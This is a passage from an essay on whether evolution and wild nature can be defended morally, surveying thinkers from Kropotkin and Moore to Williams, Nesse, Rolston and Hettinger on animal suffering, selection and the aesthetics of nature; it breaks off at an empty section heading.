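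Peter Kropotkin, a Russian geographer and anarchist, disputed the factual basis for the 1888 essay's comparison of nature to a gladiators' show. He began publishing his answer in 1890 and collected it as *Mutual Aid* (1902). As a young man travelling in Siberia, he had expected to see members of the same species competing bitterly, but he seldom did. He mostly saw animals working together to survive snow, frost and floods. Pelicans form a half-circle and drive fish towards the shore, and several burying beetles will bury a carcass too heavy for one. Kropotkin concluded that the species in which individuals help one another most tend to be the most numerous, and that the habit of helping is the root of human ethics.

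This is strong evidence against Huxley's claim that success in the struggle requires ruthless self-assertion "in all respects". It is weaker as a defence of nature, because the pelicans cooperate to eat the fish. Huxley himself had observed in the lecture that wolves can hunt in packs only if they refrain from attacking one another, but this restraint does not protect the deer they hunt.

### Moore on "more evolved" and "better"

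Huxley attacked a confusion about the word "fittest". Ten years later, in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore (1903) found a similar confusion in Spencer's use of "more evolved". Spencer had spent two chapters showing that some conduct is more evolved than other conduct, and then announced that he had shown the more evolved conduct to gain "ethical sanction". Moore replied that more evolved conduct may also be better, but that this is a separate claim, for which Spencer had given no argument.

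Moore called the underlying error the naturalistic fallacy, which is to identify goodness with some natural property, such as being pleasant or being more evolved. He held that goodness is a unique quality that nobody can define in other terms. One sign of this is that we can always sensibly ask whether a thing with the natural property is good. Someone who grants that peaceful trade is more evolved than war can still ask whether it is better, which is a different question from whether it is more evolved.

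Moore added that Spencer usually relied on a different view, that pleasure is the ultimate aim and evolution is a guide to getting it. But Spencer's premises do not fit this view either. Spencer thought he could prove that more evolved conduct is better by showing that it produces more life and that life contains more pleasure than pain. Moore pointed out that a small amount of very pleasant life may contain more pleasure than a large amount that is barely worth living. Suppose that a thousand people enjoy 50 units of pleasure each, and that a more "evolved" arrangement would support twenty thousand people with 2 units each. All of these lives would be worth living, but total pleasure would fall from 50,000 units to 40,000. If pleasure is the only good, the second arrangement is worse. Spencer could prefer it only if he thought that the quantity of life is good in itself, and he had not argued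 for that.

This objection holds even if Moore was wrong about the meaning of "good". The American philosopher William Frankena (1939), in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, objected that Moore could not call such definitions a fallacy before showing that goodness is a separate quality. Two expressions with different meanings can also refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H2O" do. Someone might therefore discover that being more evolved is the same as being better, but they would have to argue for it, and Spencer's comparison of cod with elephants is not such an argument.

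### Julian Huxley and C. D. Broad

In 1943, the biologist Julian Huxley gave a Romanes Lecture called *Evolutionary Ethics*, fifty years after his grandfather T. H. Huxley had given one. He hoped to remove the conflict that his grandfather had seen between evolution and morality. He thought that one evolutionary trend counted as progress, though he knew that evolution has many directions and that most lineages specialise, stand still or become extinct. In *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* (1942) he had described this trend as a rise in the upper limit of organisms' control over their environment and independence from it. Warm blood is an example, because it lets an animal stay active in the cold.

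He argued that human beings continue the trend by a new method, since they pass on experience through speech and writing and can choose aims consciously. From this he drew three principles: it is right to realise new possibilities in evolution, especially those that people value for their own sake; to respect individuals and encourage their fullest development; and to build a society that makes further progress of this kind possible.

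The philosopher C. D. Broad reviewed the lecture in the journal *Mind* in 1944. He held that we cannot work out what is good or what we ought to do from facts about the course of evolution alone. But he thought that once we have an ethical premise, such as that certain experiences are worth having and that we should promote them, knowledge of evolution may help us find ways to do so.

Julian Huxley's principles support Broad's view. The first principle covers possibilities that people "value for their own sake", a condition that comes from human judgement and not from the evolution of warm blood. Without this condition, the principle would recommend any new form of control over the environment, including a more efficient way to run a slave state. The condition makes the principle attractive, but it also means that our values decide which evolutionary trends count as progress. T. H. Huxley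 could have accepted most of his grandson's ethics on those terms, though he would have denied that evolution had supplied it.

### Teilhard's Omega Point and Medawar's review

Julian Huxley also wrote an admiring introduction to the English translation of *The Phenomenon of Man* (1959), by Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. Teilhard's church had refused him permission to publish the book, and it came out in French in 1955, after his death. He proposed that all matter has an inner side as well as an outer one, and that consciousness increases as matter becomes more complex. In his account, life appeared when molecules became complex enough, thought appeared with human beings, and human minds now form a layer around the Earth, which he called the noosphere. He expected these minds to draw closer until they united with one another and with God at the Omega Point,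 while each remained a distinct person.

Teilhard was also sure that humanity would get there. He reasoned that nothing could replace human beings if they failed, so they must succeed. But this assumes that evolution is certain to reach a goal, and an irreplaceable species may still become extinct.

The British biologist Peter Medawar reviewed the book in *Mind* in 1961 and called most of it nonsense. Teilhard had asked readers to treat it as a scientific work, and Medawar judged it by that standard. He complained that Teilhard took words with exact meanings in physics, such as "energy" and "force", and used them as metaphors that still sounded precise. He also found no scientific evidence that evolution has a main line of advance. Selection can remove complexity as well as add it. The ancestors of tapeworms had a gut, but tapeworms have none because they absorb food that their hosts have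 already digested.

Medawar's criticisms concern the science. Consciousness has probably increased in some lineages, as a defender of Teilhard might reply, but that would not show that things are getting better. T. H. Huxley wrote in 1892 that the amount and severity of pain increase with every advance in the scale of evolution and are greatest in civilised human beings. An animal with a richer mind can have deeper pleasures, but it can also dread the future or grieve for its young.

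Teilhard knew that readers would accuse him of ignoring evil. In an appendix on the subject, he wrote that evolution proceeds by groping and chance, with many failures for each success and many days of misery for an hour of joy. He thought the ascent could not happen without them. He hoped that hatred and conflict would die out as humanity approached Omega, but he allowed that evil might keep growing alongside good until the end.

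## Since 1966: how selection produces suffering

When Medawar reviewed Teilhard's book in 1961, many biologists still explained traits by their benefit to the species. For example, birds that lose a fight over territory may be unable to breed, and some naturalists saw this as sensible birth control that kept the population from growing too large. The American biologist George C. Williams attacked such explanations in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). Stearns (2011), in *George Christopher Williams*, credits him with fundamentally changing how biologists think by emphasising that selection acts much more effectively on genes and individuals than on groups or species. If so, we should not be surprised by traits that harm the species, like the gene variants in house mice, or by traits that make animals miserable.

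### Genes, relatives and groups

Suppose most birds in a flock breed less when food is short, while a few breed as much as they can. The restrained birds may save the whole flock from starving. But the others leave more young, so if the difference is heritable, restraint becomes rarer. ProSocial World's *Williams Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* explains that selection depends on relative fitness, which is how well an animal reproduces compared with those around it, and that traits that increase relative fitness are often bad for the group.

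Biologists still disagree about how often selection between groups overcomes this. The Evolution and Medicine Review endorses a fiftieth-anniversary article in which the biologist Boomsma calls Williams's synthesis "as valid as ever". Sober and Wilson, in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, call Williams's book a landmark but think he was wrong about group selection. The dispute matters less for welfare than one might expect, because groups spread by lasting and multiplying, whether or not their members are happy.

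Animals do make sacrifices, especially for relatives. Williams (1988), in *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective*, sets out the explanation that William Hamilton gave in 1964. Selection favours helping a relative when

r × b > c

Here b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper, both measured by how much they change the number of gene copies each animal passes on. r is the chance that the relative has inherited the same copy of any given gene. It is one half for a child or a full sibling and one quarter for a nephew. A gene that makes a mother feed her young can therefore spread even if she goes hungry, because each of her young has a one in two chance of carrying it.

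This is good for the young, but the rule leaves out how the mother feels. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse observes in *Anxiety Disorders in Evolutionary Perspective* that some parents are consumed by fears for their children's welfare. He calls this a perfectly natural response that benefits genes more than the anxious people themselves.

### Wasps that eat living hosts

The wasps that troubled Darwin are parasitoids, insects whose larvae feed on another animal and kill it. Their superfamily contains more species than all vertebrates combined, according to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould in *Nonmoral Nature*. In some species the female pierces a caterpillar and lays her eggs inside it. In others she lays an egg on its surface and injects a toxin that paralyses it, because an active caterpillar would knock the egg off. The larva eats the fat and digestive organs first and leaves the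 heart and central nervous system until last.

Selection explains this order well. A larva that ate the heart first would soon have only decaying food, so larvae that kept their host alive for longer were more likely to become adults. If the caterpillar can feel, it may suffer more because of the delay, but its suffering would do nothing to reduce the number of wasps.

We don't know whether the caterpillar suffers. Jean-Henri Fabre, the French entomologist, showed that some paralysed victims were still alive by feeding them sugar water. Gould describes caterpillars that writhe while as many as three thousand larvae feed inside them, but he suspects the writhing is a response to the commotion rather than to pain. The wasps are therefore clear evidence of what selection can produce, but weaker evidence of suffering than similar behaviour in birds or mammals would be.

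Selection also acts on the hosts. Some caterpillars wrap the wasp's egg in blood cells, which harden and suffocate it. When a certain wasp attacks, caterpillars of the genus *Hapalia* drop from their leaf and hang on a silk thread, but the wasp may run down the thread and lay its eggs anyway. Biologists call such a sequence an arms race. They also speak of the Red Queen principle, after the Lewis Carroll character who, as *On aims and methods of psychiatry* puts it, runs ever faster just to remain where she is.

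Predators and their prey can have arms races too. If wolves and deer both become 10 per cent faster over many generations, the wolves may catch as many deer as before, while both species spend more energy on running.

An animal may also be unable to give up the trait that exposes it to danger. Williams cites Merlin Tuttle and Michael Ryan's study of a bat that finds frogs by their mating calls. A silent male frog would be safer but would have trouble attracting a female. If calling brings a male more offspring on average than silence, selection will maintain it even though bats eat some of the callers.

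### Conflict within families

Relatives share only some of their genes, so their interests overlap only partly. The biologist Robert Trivers applied this in 1974 to the noisy conflicts between mothers and young over weaning. Suppose a little more milk would benefit one kitten by 10 units but make its brother lose 15. The mother is equally related to both, so she does better by refusing. But the brother's loss matters only half as much to the spread of the kitten's genes, which reduces it to 7.5, so the kitten does better by demanding the milk. They disagree in this way whenever the brother's loss is between one and two times the kitten's gain.

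Valerie Gargett watched a larger black eagle chick attack its smaller nest mate hundreds of times over three days, until the smaller one died of its wounds and starvation. To see how this could evolve, suppose that the smaller chick had only a 10 per cent chance of surviving anyway. In selection, a full sibling's survival counts half as much as the chick's own, so the smaller chick's death is equivalent to the killer losing 5 percentage points of its own chance of survival. If having the nest to itself raises the killer's chance by more than that, selection can favour the attacks. When the gain is below 10 points, the parents would have more surviving young if they could stop the attacks.

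Mates may have no genes in common except those in their young. Sarah Blaffer Hrdy studied langurs, monkeys that often live in groups of related females with one dominant male. A male who defeats him may try to kill the infants that are still nursing. Nursing can delay a female's next ovulation, so the newcomer can father young sooner if her infant dies. The mother fights back, often with the help of an aunt or grandmother, but the male is larger and can kill the infant with one bite.

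Williams points out that when a male kills an infant, the mother loses a great deal, while he gains only a little time. Selection can still favour infanticide, even though the total loss exceeds the gain, because each animal's genes spread or disappear according to its own success and that of its relatives. The mother soon mates with the killer. If infanticide helps a male even slightly, her genes also spread more if her sons practise it when they take over a group.

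Such killings are common enough to matter. About 8 per cent of the young in one colony of ground squirrels were killed by their own species, and infanticide affected nearly half the litters in a colony of prairie dogs. Williams also compared wild animals with the people of Houston, which then seemed to have the highest murder rate of any major American city, at 3 in 10,000 a year. At that rate, an observer would have to watch ten residents for three centuries, or three thousand human years, to be likely to see one murder. Observers who watch a wild population for a thousand hours tend to record at least one death from fighting between neighbours. Even if they could see a hundred animals the whole time, that is only about eleven animal-years. The comparison is rough, partly because Houston has courts and hospitals, but it is hard to reconcile with the belief that animals rarely kill their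 own kind.

### Genes that help early and harm late

Williams had proposed an explanation of ageing in 1957. A gene may have several effects, some of which appear only late in life. In his example, a gene helps bones to harden while an animal is growing but later hardens its arteries. Such a gene can spread because fewer animals live long enough to suffer the later effect than to benefit from the earlier one.

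Suppose predators and disease kill 30 per cent of a species every year, whatever their age, and the survivors breed once a year from the age of one. Only about 3 in 100 would live to be ten. A gene that killed every carrier just before its tenth birthday would reduce carriers' expected offspring by about 4 per cent. If it also gave them 10 per cent more young in every earlier year, they would have nearly 6 per cent more offspring than non-carriers on average, and the gene would spread.

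The same calculation implies that few wild animals would live long enough to be harmed by the gene. In the essay *Evolution is good*, Tim Tyler uses this to defend nature, noting that most organisms die before they age, so ageing causes little suffering in the wild. This is probably true of many species, but it is a limited defence because those animals die of other causes. Protecting an animal from hunger and predators also gives the gene's later effects more time to appear.

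### Why fear is so easily set off

An animal hears a rustle that might be a predator. Suppose that fleeing costs it 200 units of energy whether or not a predator is there, that being caught costs 20,000, and that fleeing always works. If p is the probability of a predator, fleeing pays on average when

p × 20,000 > 200, or p > 1/100

An animal that hears a hundred rustles, each carrying a 2 per cent risk, loses 20,000 units if it runs from all of them and about 40,000 if it ignores them. It does better to run every time, even though about 98 of the alarms are false. At a risk of exactly 1 per cent, it loses the same amount whether it runs or stays, and 99 alarms in 100 are false.

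In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) gets the same threshold from figures half as large. People tolerate smoke detectors that go off over burnt toast because a missed fire would be far worse. His conclusion that 99 per cent of responses will be false alarms is true only of signals right at the threshold. If half of loud crashes come from predators, only half the alarms they set off will be false. The proportion of false alarms over an animal's whole life depends on how often it hears crashes and how often it hears faint rustles.

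The rule helps explain suffering, since panic and pain are unpleasant even when there is no danger. But it measures harm only by its effect on reproduction, so if terror became ten times more unpleasant without using more energy or doing more damage, the threshold would stay at 1 in 100. Nesse concludes that doctors can often suppress pain, fever or anxiety safely because the response was stronger than the situation required. They still need to be careful, because a patient who cannot cough after surgery may develop pneumonia.

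It is uncertain how much human anxiety the rule explains. Nesse writes that there are no data on how anxiety affected reproduction in ancestral environments, so it is hard to say what level was best. He also thinks people have too little fear of some modern dangers, such as guns and fast driving.

Harrington (2026), in *Evolution, Suffering, and the Moral Texture of Creation*, adds psychological evidence that bad experiences tend to have stronger and more lasting effects than good ones. He also suggests that negative states are often more frequent. The false-alarm argument doesn't show that they are more frequent, because an animal that panics needlessly ten times a day, for a few seconds each time, may be calm the rest of the day.

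### Why satisfaction fades

*Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, by the economists Rayo and Becker (2005; final version 2007), treats happiness as a tool for comparing choices. In their model, the brain can produce only so much happiness or unhappiness, and a person cannot tell two options apart if the difference in expected happiness is too small.

Suppose that happiness runs from 0 to 1 and that a forager cannot detect differences below 0.05. If the scale is spread evenly over harvests of 0 to 1,000 fruits, a harvest of 120 feels only 0.02 better than one of 100, so the forager has no reason to prefer the tree that yields more. If the same scale covers only harvests of 90 to 130, those two harvests differ by 0.5. The forager now chooses better, but any harvest above 130 feels the same as 130. Eyes have a similar limit with light, and the pupil adjusts to the surrounding brightness.

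Rayo and Becker show that under their assumptions the best arrangement is extreme. Happiness is 1 if the harvest reaches a reference point and 0 if it falls short, and when the undetectable difference is very small, the reference point is the harvest that a person choosing well should expect. This expectation has to keep up with conditions. If good and bad conditions persist, yesterday's harvest is a useful guide to today's. If a drought affects everyone, the neighbours' average is a useful guide, because comparing oneself with them separates bad choices from bad weather. When both apply, the reference point is

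own last harvest + neighbours' average now − neighbours' last average

Suppose everyone has been gathering 10 fruits a day and the neighbours start to gather 15. A forager who still gathers 10 has a reference point of 10 + 15 − 10 = 15, and is unhappy. The next day the reference point is 10 + 15 − 15 = 10, and the unhappiness ends. Happiness from lasting good fortune fades in the same way, so in the model average happiness is the same in every period, however large past harvests were.

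This explains why people who get what they wanted so often want more, but it doesn't show that they are unhappy on average. Rayo and Becker's results are the same whatever the highest and lowest levels of happiness are, so the scale could run from agony to relief or from calm to delight. Disappointments also fade in the model, which is good for people who become disabled or poor. The model describes adaptations to ancestral hunter-gatherer life, which people may be able to work around. Cato Unbound's *The Artificiality of Happiness* (2007) suggests that some kinds of experience may fade less than others, and that people could learn to arrange their work and play accordingly.

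Fading satisfaction matters more because people cannot easily stop striving. In *Why is life so full of suffering?* (2002), Nesse argues that people pursue goals they cannot reach because those who gave up difficult goals had fewer children. His clearest example is a parent who repeatedly fails to protect a child but cannot stop trying.

### Is nature immoral or only non-moral?

Gould and Williams drew different conclusions from facts like these. Gould held that nature "contains no moral messages framed in human terms". The wasps' habits are a strategy that works for wasps, and he thought it inappropriate even to ask, in our terms, why such cruelty exists. He also worried about the practical consequences, since people had used supposed lessons from nature to support eugenics.

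Williams thought T. H. Huxley was too mild in accusing nature of "moral indifference", and accused it of "gross immorality" instead. He argued that indifference might describe lightning, but not a rattlesnake, whose fangs and venom are suited to killing in every detail. Pacifists call war immoral because it systematically produces results they find repugnant, even when nobody has made a consciously evil decision. Williams condemned natural selection in the same sense, without claiming that anyone intended the harm.

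Both men denied that nature can teach us how to behave, so part of the dispute is over a word. "Immoral" usually describes agents who could have done otherwise, and Gould had good reason to avoid it. But the results can still be bad, as with Huxley's "non-moral" nature. The death of a langur infant is bad for the infant whether or not the male is to blame. Williams was also right to distinguish the snake from lightning, because a predator's weapons can become better at killing its prey over the generations, while lightning doesn't get better at hitting people.

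Williams's verdict goes beyond his evidence in other ways. His list of animal "sins" includes not only infanticide but also masturbation and homosexual behaviour, which need not hurt anyone. He also calls selection a process for "maximizing short-sighted selfishness", but in his sense a mother who feeds her young is selfish, because she is helping copies of her own genes. Selfishness in this sense is a poor measure of how badly animals' lives go. To show that natural selection may be worse than war, as he claimed, he needed to weigh the pleasures it has produced as well as the pains.

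The theologian John Cobb (1988), in *Befriending an Amoral Nature*, replied that moral judgements of nature are out of place and that concern for kin is not inherently evil in human society. He proposed that people try to extend their sense of kinship to the whole human race. Williams (1988), in *Reply to Comments on "Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective"*, agreed that people should widen their sympathy, but answered that selection for helping kin also favours the neglect of stepchildren.

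Williams did see hope in selection's lack of foresight. Selection for swinging through trees helped produce a hand that can turn a doorknob, and in the same way, abilities that evolved for helping relatives and striking bargains can be used to help strangers. Hrdy (1988), in *Comments on George Williams's Essay on Morality and Nature*, was less hopeful, doubting that anyone could devise a widely acceptable moral system without some marks of this selfish ancestry.

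### The case from cooperation

Tyler argues that biologists have slandered nature. Like Darwin, he reasons that pain makes animals less effective, so selection should remove it where it serves no purpose. His example is human back pain, which he attributes to our fairly recent upright posture and expects selection to reduce. He also points out that parasites often benefit from keeping their hosts fairly healthy, and that animals settle many contests over mates by display instead of fighting.

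There is much truth in this, but an alarm that is useless 99 times can still be worth having for the hundredth. Selection also does not tend to remove suffering that one animal's success imposes on another, such as whatever the caterpillar feels as a parasitoid eats it. The parasitoid keeps its host in good condition only until it has finished eating.

Tyler's strongest evidence is the amount of cooperation in nature, which impressed Kropotkin too. Ground squirrels give alarm calls mostly when close relatives are near, and unrelated neighbours can benefit from hearing them. Ants protect aphids from predators and eat their sugary secretions in return. Tyler also describes each human being as a huge colony of microscopic organisms. The cells of a body normally come from one fertilised egg, so the coefficient of relatedness in Hamilton's rule is close to 1. A skin cell's death can therefore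 benefit the body, whose eggs or sperm pass on copies of the cell's genes. When animals or cells depend on the same offspring for their genes' success, harming one another reduces that success more, and selection can make them remarkably helpful.

This refutes the claim that selection produces only conflict. It is weaker evidence about welfare within the group, because animals can cooperate without being content. A group of monkeys may be peaceful because subordinates give up feeding places when stronger monkeys threaten them. Cells presumably cooperate without feeling anything. Their joining into larger organisms made it possible for some of those organisms to feel, and such an animal can be in pain while its cells cooperate perfectly.

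As with Kropotkin's pelicans, teamwork can harm outsiders. Williams reports that two hyenas together are more than twice as likely as one to take a wildebeest calf from a mother defending it.

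## Since 1984: whether nature's beauty counts in its favour

Some people accept that wild animals suffer but still want nature left as it is because it is beautiful. Tomasik (2013), an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, recalls in *Beauty-Driven Morality* someone in a waiting room telling him that suffering isn't really bad, and that we should change nature as little as possible because it is so beautifully complex. Several close friends had already told him much the same.

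An appeal to beauty like this can involve three different questions:

1. If something is bad for those it affects, is it less beautiful for that reason?
2. Does beauty have a value that we can weigh against suffering?
3. Is the beauty of a process evidence that the process is good for the creatures in it?

All three take for granted that wild nature is beautiful. Some philosophers have claimed that it is beautiful almost without exception.

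### Positive aesthetics

Positive aesthetics is the view that nature untouched by humans is wholly or mainly beautiful. The philosopher Allen Carlson stated it most famously in 1984, when he wrote that untouched nature is graceful, delicate, unified and orderly, and that negative judgements of it "have little or no place". *Ugliness and Nature* (Brady 2010) separates stronger forms of the view from weaker ones. The strongest is that all of the natural world is beautiful, and a much weaker one is that untouched nature has more aesthetic value than nature that people have altered. An ugly swamp could fit the weaker claim if it looked better than the drained field that replaced it.

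Hettinger (2011), in *Evaluating Positive Aesthetics*, compares the versions that philosophers have defended. They include the following:

- Eugene Hargrove held that nature has no ugly qualities at all.
- Glenn Parsons and, for many years, Carlson held that a natural thing may have ugly qualities, but that its beautiful ones outweigh them.
- Holmes Rolston III held that nature as a whole is beautiful, although some things in it are ugly.

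Carlson's argument began with art. A cubist portrait looks clumsy to someone who takes it for a failed realistic one, so we have to see a work in the right category to appreciate it. He thought that science supplies the right categories for nature, and continued roughly as follows:

1. We appreciate a natural thing properly only when we see it as science describes it.
2. When scientists choose between descriptions, they tend to prefer those that make the world appear more unified, orderly and harmonious.
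3. Unity, order and harmony are qualities that we find beautiful.
4. So natural things look beautiful when we appreciate them properly.

Knowledge often has this effect. Hettinger's examples include a drab tundra plant, which looks different once you learn that it is a hundred years old and has survived 80-mile-an-hour winds. But he objects that Carlson's argument would work equally well for a lifeless, colourless and inert world if scientists could understand it. Forests, rivers and animals would then add nothing to the case for nature's beauty. Scientists can also understand diseases and deformities, and the philosopher Malcolm Budd, whom Brady quotes, replied that a grossly malformed animal remains grotesque however well science explains it.

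Carlson later gave up the general claim. In *Functional Beauty* (2008), he and Parsons argued that living things are beautiful when they look fit for what they do, as a cheetah looks built for speed. Damaged, diseased and malformed animals look unfit, so Parsons and Carlson accepted that these are ugly. They kept positive aesthetics only for things such as rocks, which in their view cannot malfunction.

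### The rotting elk

Rolston's version is compatible with this concession because he never claimed that every natural thing is beautiful. In a passage that Hettinger quotes, Rolston imagines hikers who come upon a rotting elk carcass full of maggots. They find it revolting, and he agrees that it is ugly, but he compares the sight to a single frame of a film. The elk's nutrients return to the soil, the maggots become flies, birds eat the flies, and natural selection leaves the next generation of elk better adapted. He thinks that once the hikers see the carcass as part of this process, its ugliness mellows without disappearing and adds to the beauty of the whole.

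Brady answers that a scab is part of how skin heals, but knowing this doesn't make it beautiful. Similarly, hikers who learn some ecology may come to admire the ecosystem, but the carcass still looks and smells as bad as before. This is a good reply to anyone who says that the carcass itself becomes beautiful, but a weaker one to Rolston, who admits that some of the ugliness remains.

The philosopher Yuriko Saito made a different objection in 1998. She argued that if we must always see natural things in their context, we can appreciate only the entire global ecosphere. Hettinger replies that we can focus on one part of a painting while keeping the rest in mind.

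Rolston is right that context matters, but the context he gives is selective. It includes the soil, the flies, the birds and later generations of elk, but leaves out how this elk died, which may have been by starving or being eaten alive.

### For whom is the whole valuable?

Rolston (1992), in *Disvalues in Nature*, made a similar argument about value in general. He argued that predation, parasitism, disasters, waste, suffering and death are local harms that contribute to a valuable whole. When a predator kills, he wrote, "There is not value loss so much as value capture", because the energy and nutrients pass from one life to another. Predation also helped to produce the speed, sharp senses and intelligence that people admire in both hunters and hunted, so he thought a world of only plants and grazers would be poorer. He accepted that some harms bring no benefit, as when an elk treads on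 a thrush's nest and kills the young birds, but argued that a world in which animals move freely must contain some accidents.

He did not mean welfare by "value", and he doubted that adding up pleasures and pains was the right way to judge predation. He was impressed that life on Earth has become more diverse and complex. In *Naturalizing and Systematizing Evil*, Rolston (2003) mentions orcas that toss struggling sea lions into the air and prolong their agony. He then asks whether the evils on Earth "integrate well" into its power to produce more diverse and complex life. That question leaves open whether the sea lions have good lives.

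One of Rolston's examples, the Salt Creek pupfish of Death Valley, shows that a species can do well while most of its members die. Several thousand of these fish survive each winter in permanent springs. Their numbers grow a hundredfold when the water spreads in spring, but the streams dry up in summer. If the population then returns to its original size, 99 of every 100 fish have died. Rolston saw exuberance here more than waste, partly because other organisms eat the dead fish. The scavengers benefit, but if a pupfish can suffer, being eaten afterwards does not make its death in a drying stream any better for the fish.

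Rolston also wrote that being eaten is not always bad "from the perspective of the prey species". But a species has no experiences, and so no perspective. As Current Affairs' *Who Is Nature For?* (2021) puts it, "species do not experience harms—individuals do." Rolston's focus on species is common. Sandler and Palmer (2025), in *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering*, observe that conservation has historically been about species, communities and systems, not individual animals. This may be a sensible way to prevent extinctions, but preventing extinctions is a different aim from improving the animals' lives.

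The natural world is valuable to some of those in it, including predators that eat well and people who enjoy looking at it. Rolston could add that diversity and complexity are good in themselves, whether or not they are good for anyone. Many people seem to believe something like this when they regret the extinction of a beetle that nobody had ever seen. This position is coherent, but it doesn't imply that the animals' lives go well.

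Rolston did have an argument about the animals themselves. Like Darwin, he thought selection removes pain that serves no function, but this does little to reassure us about animals that die before they can breed.

Rolston ended with the stronger claim that, as far as we can see, a world with this general character is the only one possible under Earth's natural conditions, and so it "ought also to be". Even if he was right about what is possible, the conclusion doesn't follow. If a surgeon can save a patient only by amputating a leg, the amputation is right because death would be worse. To defend nature in the same way, Rolston would have to compare it with the alternatives, such as an Earth without sentient animals or one where people had found ways to reduce the suffering.

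### Watching wolves kill an elk

Many visitors to Yellowstone National Park hope to see wolves bring down an elk. Hettinger (2010), in *Animal Beauty, Ethics, and Environmental Preservation*, asks whether they are right to enjoy the sight. Saito had argued that it is wrong to take aesthetic pleasure in a natural disaster that makes people suffer, just as it is wrong to enjoy the mushroom cloud of an atomic bomb. She wondered whether an elk's suffering was any different, and worried that treating it differently would unfairly favour our own species, but her conclusion covered only human victims.

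A sight might be wrong to enjoy and still be beautiful. Philosophers of art disagree about how moral and artistic value are connected. Radical autonomists think moral judgements do not apply to art at all. Moderate autonomists think we may judge a work morally, but that its moral faults never make it worse as art. On their view, *Triumph of the Will*, Leni Riefenstahl's film glorifying Hitler, could be depraved and still be a great film. The British philosopher Berys Gaut defended the opposing view, which he called ethicism. He held that if a work expresses a morally bad attitude, it is worse as art to that extent. An ethicist can still think Riefenstahl's film is powerful, but will count its glorification of Hitler as an artistic flaw.

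Ethicism is hard to apply to wolves hunting an elk because the hunt expresses no attitude, whereas a film can express approval of cruelty and invite the audience to share it. An ethicist about art could therefore agree with an autonomist that the elk's suffering doesn't make the hunt any less beautiful.

Hettinger takes a broader view, which he calls interactionism. He thinks moral and other values can affect aesthetic value even when nobody has expressed a bad attitude. His example is a sunset coloured by pollution. Someone who knows that the particles damage lungs and acidify lakes may picture the dead fish and take less delight in the sky, and Hettinger thinks this person is judging the sunset correctly. An autonomist could reply that the viewer is sadder but the sunset looks the same. This reply seems reasonable if the beauty consists only of colours and shapes. It is less convincing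 about a hunt, because people admire a hunt partly as a struggle for life, and they cannot understand it as one if they ignore what the elk stands to lose.

Although he is an interactionist, Hettinger argues that suffering may make the hunt more beautiful, not uglier, in the sad and difficult way that the philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer calls "terrible beauty". He adds that a positive response is appropriate, in the words of his outline of the paper, "only if it includes significant sympathy for the prey".

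Brady gives a simpler account of a cheetah chasing and killing a gazelle, in which the chase is beautiful, the kill is revolting, and neither cancels the other. Her account fits the mixed feelings many people have about such scenes. It also avoids an awkward implication of Hettinger's account, that a quick and painless kill might be less profound to watch.

Hettinger's defence of the tourists also depends on the claim that they have no duty to rescue the elk. If a cougar attacked a child, we would have a duty to help, and he thinks this is why it would be wrong to enjoy the sight. An elk that people save from wolves may starve later in the winter, and the wolves still have to eat. He suggests the best way to reduce the suffering would be to give both predators and prey contraceptives. But he believes this would be wrong even if it reduced total suffering and death, because it would seriously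 compromise the animals' independence and "wild integrity".

The lack of a duty to rescue does not by itself make enjoyment appropriate. Someone on a cliff who cannot reach a drowning fisherman has no duty to save him, but it would be callous to enjoy the scene. Hettinger's requirement that spectators feel sympathy handles this case better, though sympathy improves only the spectator's response and does not help the elk.

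Hettinger's objection to contraception requires wildness to matter more than the suffering that contraception would prevent. But wildness may not be a separate consideration from beauty. *Movement, Wildness and Animal Aesthetics* treats wildness as the primary aesthetic quality of the way animals move. If that is correct, some of what he wants to protect by leaving the animals alone is their beauty, and he should not count it twice. Another reason for caution is that contraception might disrupt an ecosystem and cause more suffering than it prevented, but this is a concern about the animals' welfare, which someone who placed no value on wildness could share.

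### Weighing beauty against suffering

Hettinger argues that beauty is an important value and more than a tie-breaker. He points out that people buy art with money that could have saved lives. He also cites the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who thought it was not obviously wrong for Churchill to protect London's art during the Blitz when the resources could have saved people. But a doctor with one heart to transplant should not choose a patient for being better-looking. Hettinger suggests that the moral equality of persons might explain this, and that beauty may properly count for more in our treatment of animals.

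The example of wartime London supports at most a limited conclusion. Protecting the paintings meant failing to save some people, but the bombing killed them. Leaving wild animals alone is similar. Releasing wolves into a park because they look magnificent is harder to justify by this example, since people then help cause the deaths of elk.

It also matters whether beauty has value when nobody sees it. Rolston (2002), in *From Beauty to Duty*, says that aesthetic experience of nature begins only when humans arrive. Marmots do not enjoy the view. A running impala's muscular power exists without us, but the experience of its beauty does not. If beauty is valuable only because people enjoy it, it can do little to offset the many deaths that nobody sees. G. E. Moore, by contrast, argued in *Principia Ethica* that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody could ever see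 either. On that view, the beauty of unvisited forests counts too, though we would still need to decide how much suffering it could outweigh.

Rolston himself warned against basing an environmental ethic on beauty alone. He wrote that he would wrong his wife if he valued her only for being beautiful, since she has a good of her own, and that the same may be true of sandhill cranes. This is a good reason to also ask how well the cranes' lives go.

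Tomasik thinks people who defend nature for its beauty let a feeling of awe decide a moral question. Mill had made a similar complaint. Tomasik compares them to people who feel disgust at a harmless act and conclude that it is wrong. But he admits that his own concern about suffering also comes from feelings, so he cannot dismiss their view just by explaining where it came from. He attributes the disagreement to a difference in "brain wiring" and compares it to an argument with an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paper clips.

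He is more hopeful about changing people's minds because people, unlike the machine, usually care about harm as well. Ecosystems may look elegant when considered as wholes over long periods, but they can look quite different when we picture one gazelle, still conscious, with its intestines torn out. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Five questions about wild animal suffering* likewise suggests that people may neglect this suffering because it is hidden and because they romanticise nature.

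A close view can also mislead, since the last minutes of a gazelle's life may be nothing like the rest of it. But anyone who says that beauty outweighs suffering needs some idea of how much suffering there is, and they can't get that by looking only at the whole ecosystem. Tomasik still recommends compromising with people who value natural beauty, partly for strategic reasons and partly because their preferences may matter too.

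### Whether beauty is evidence of good lives

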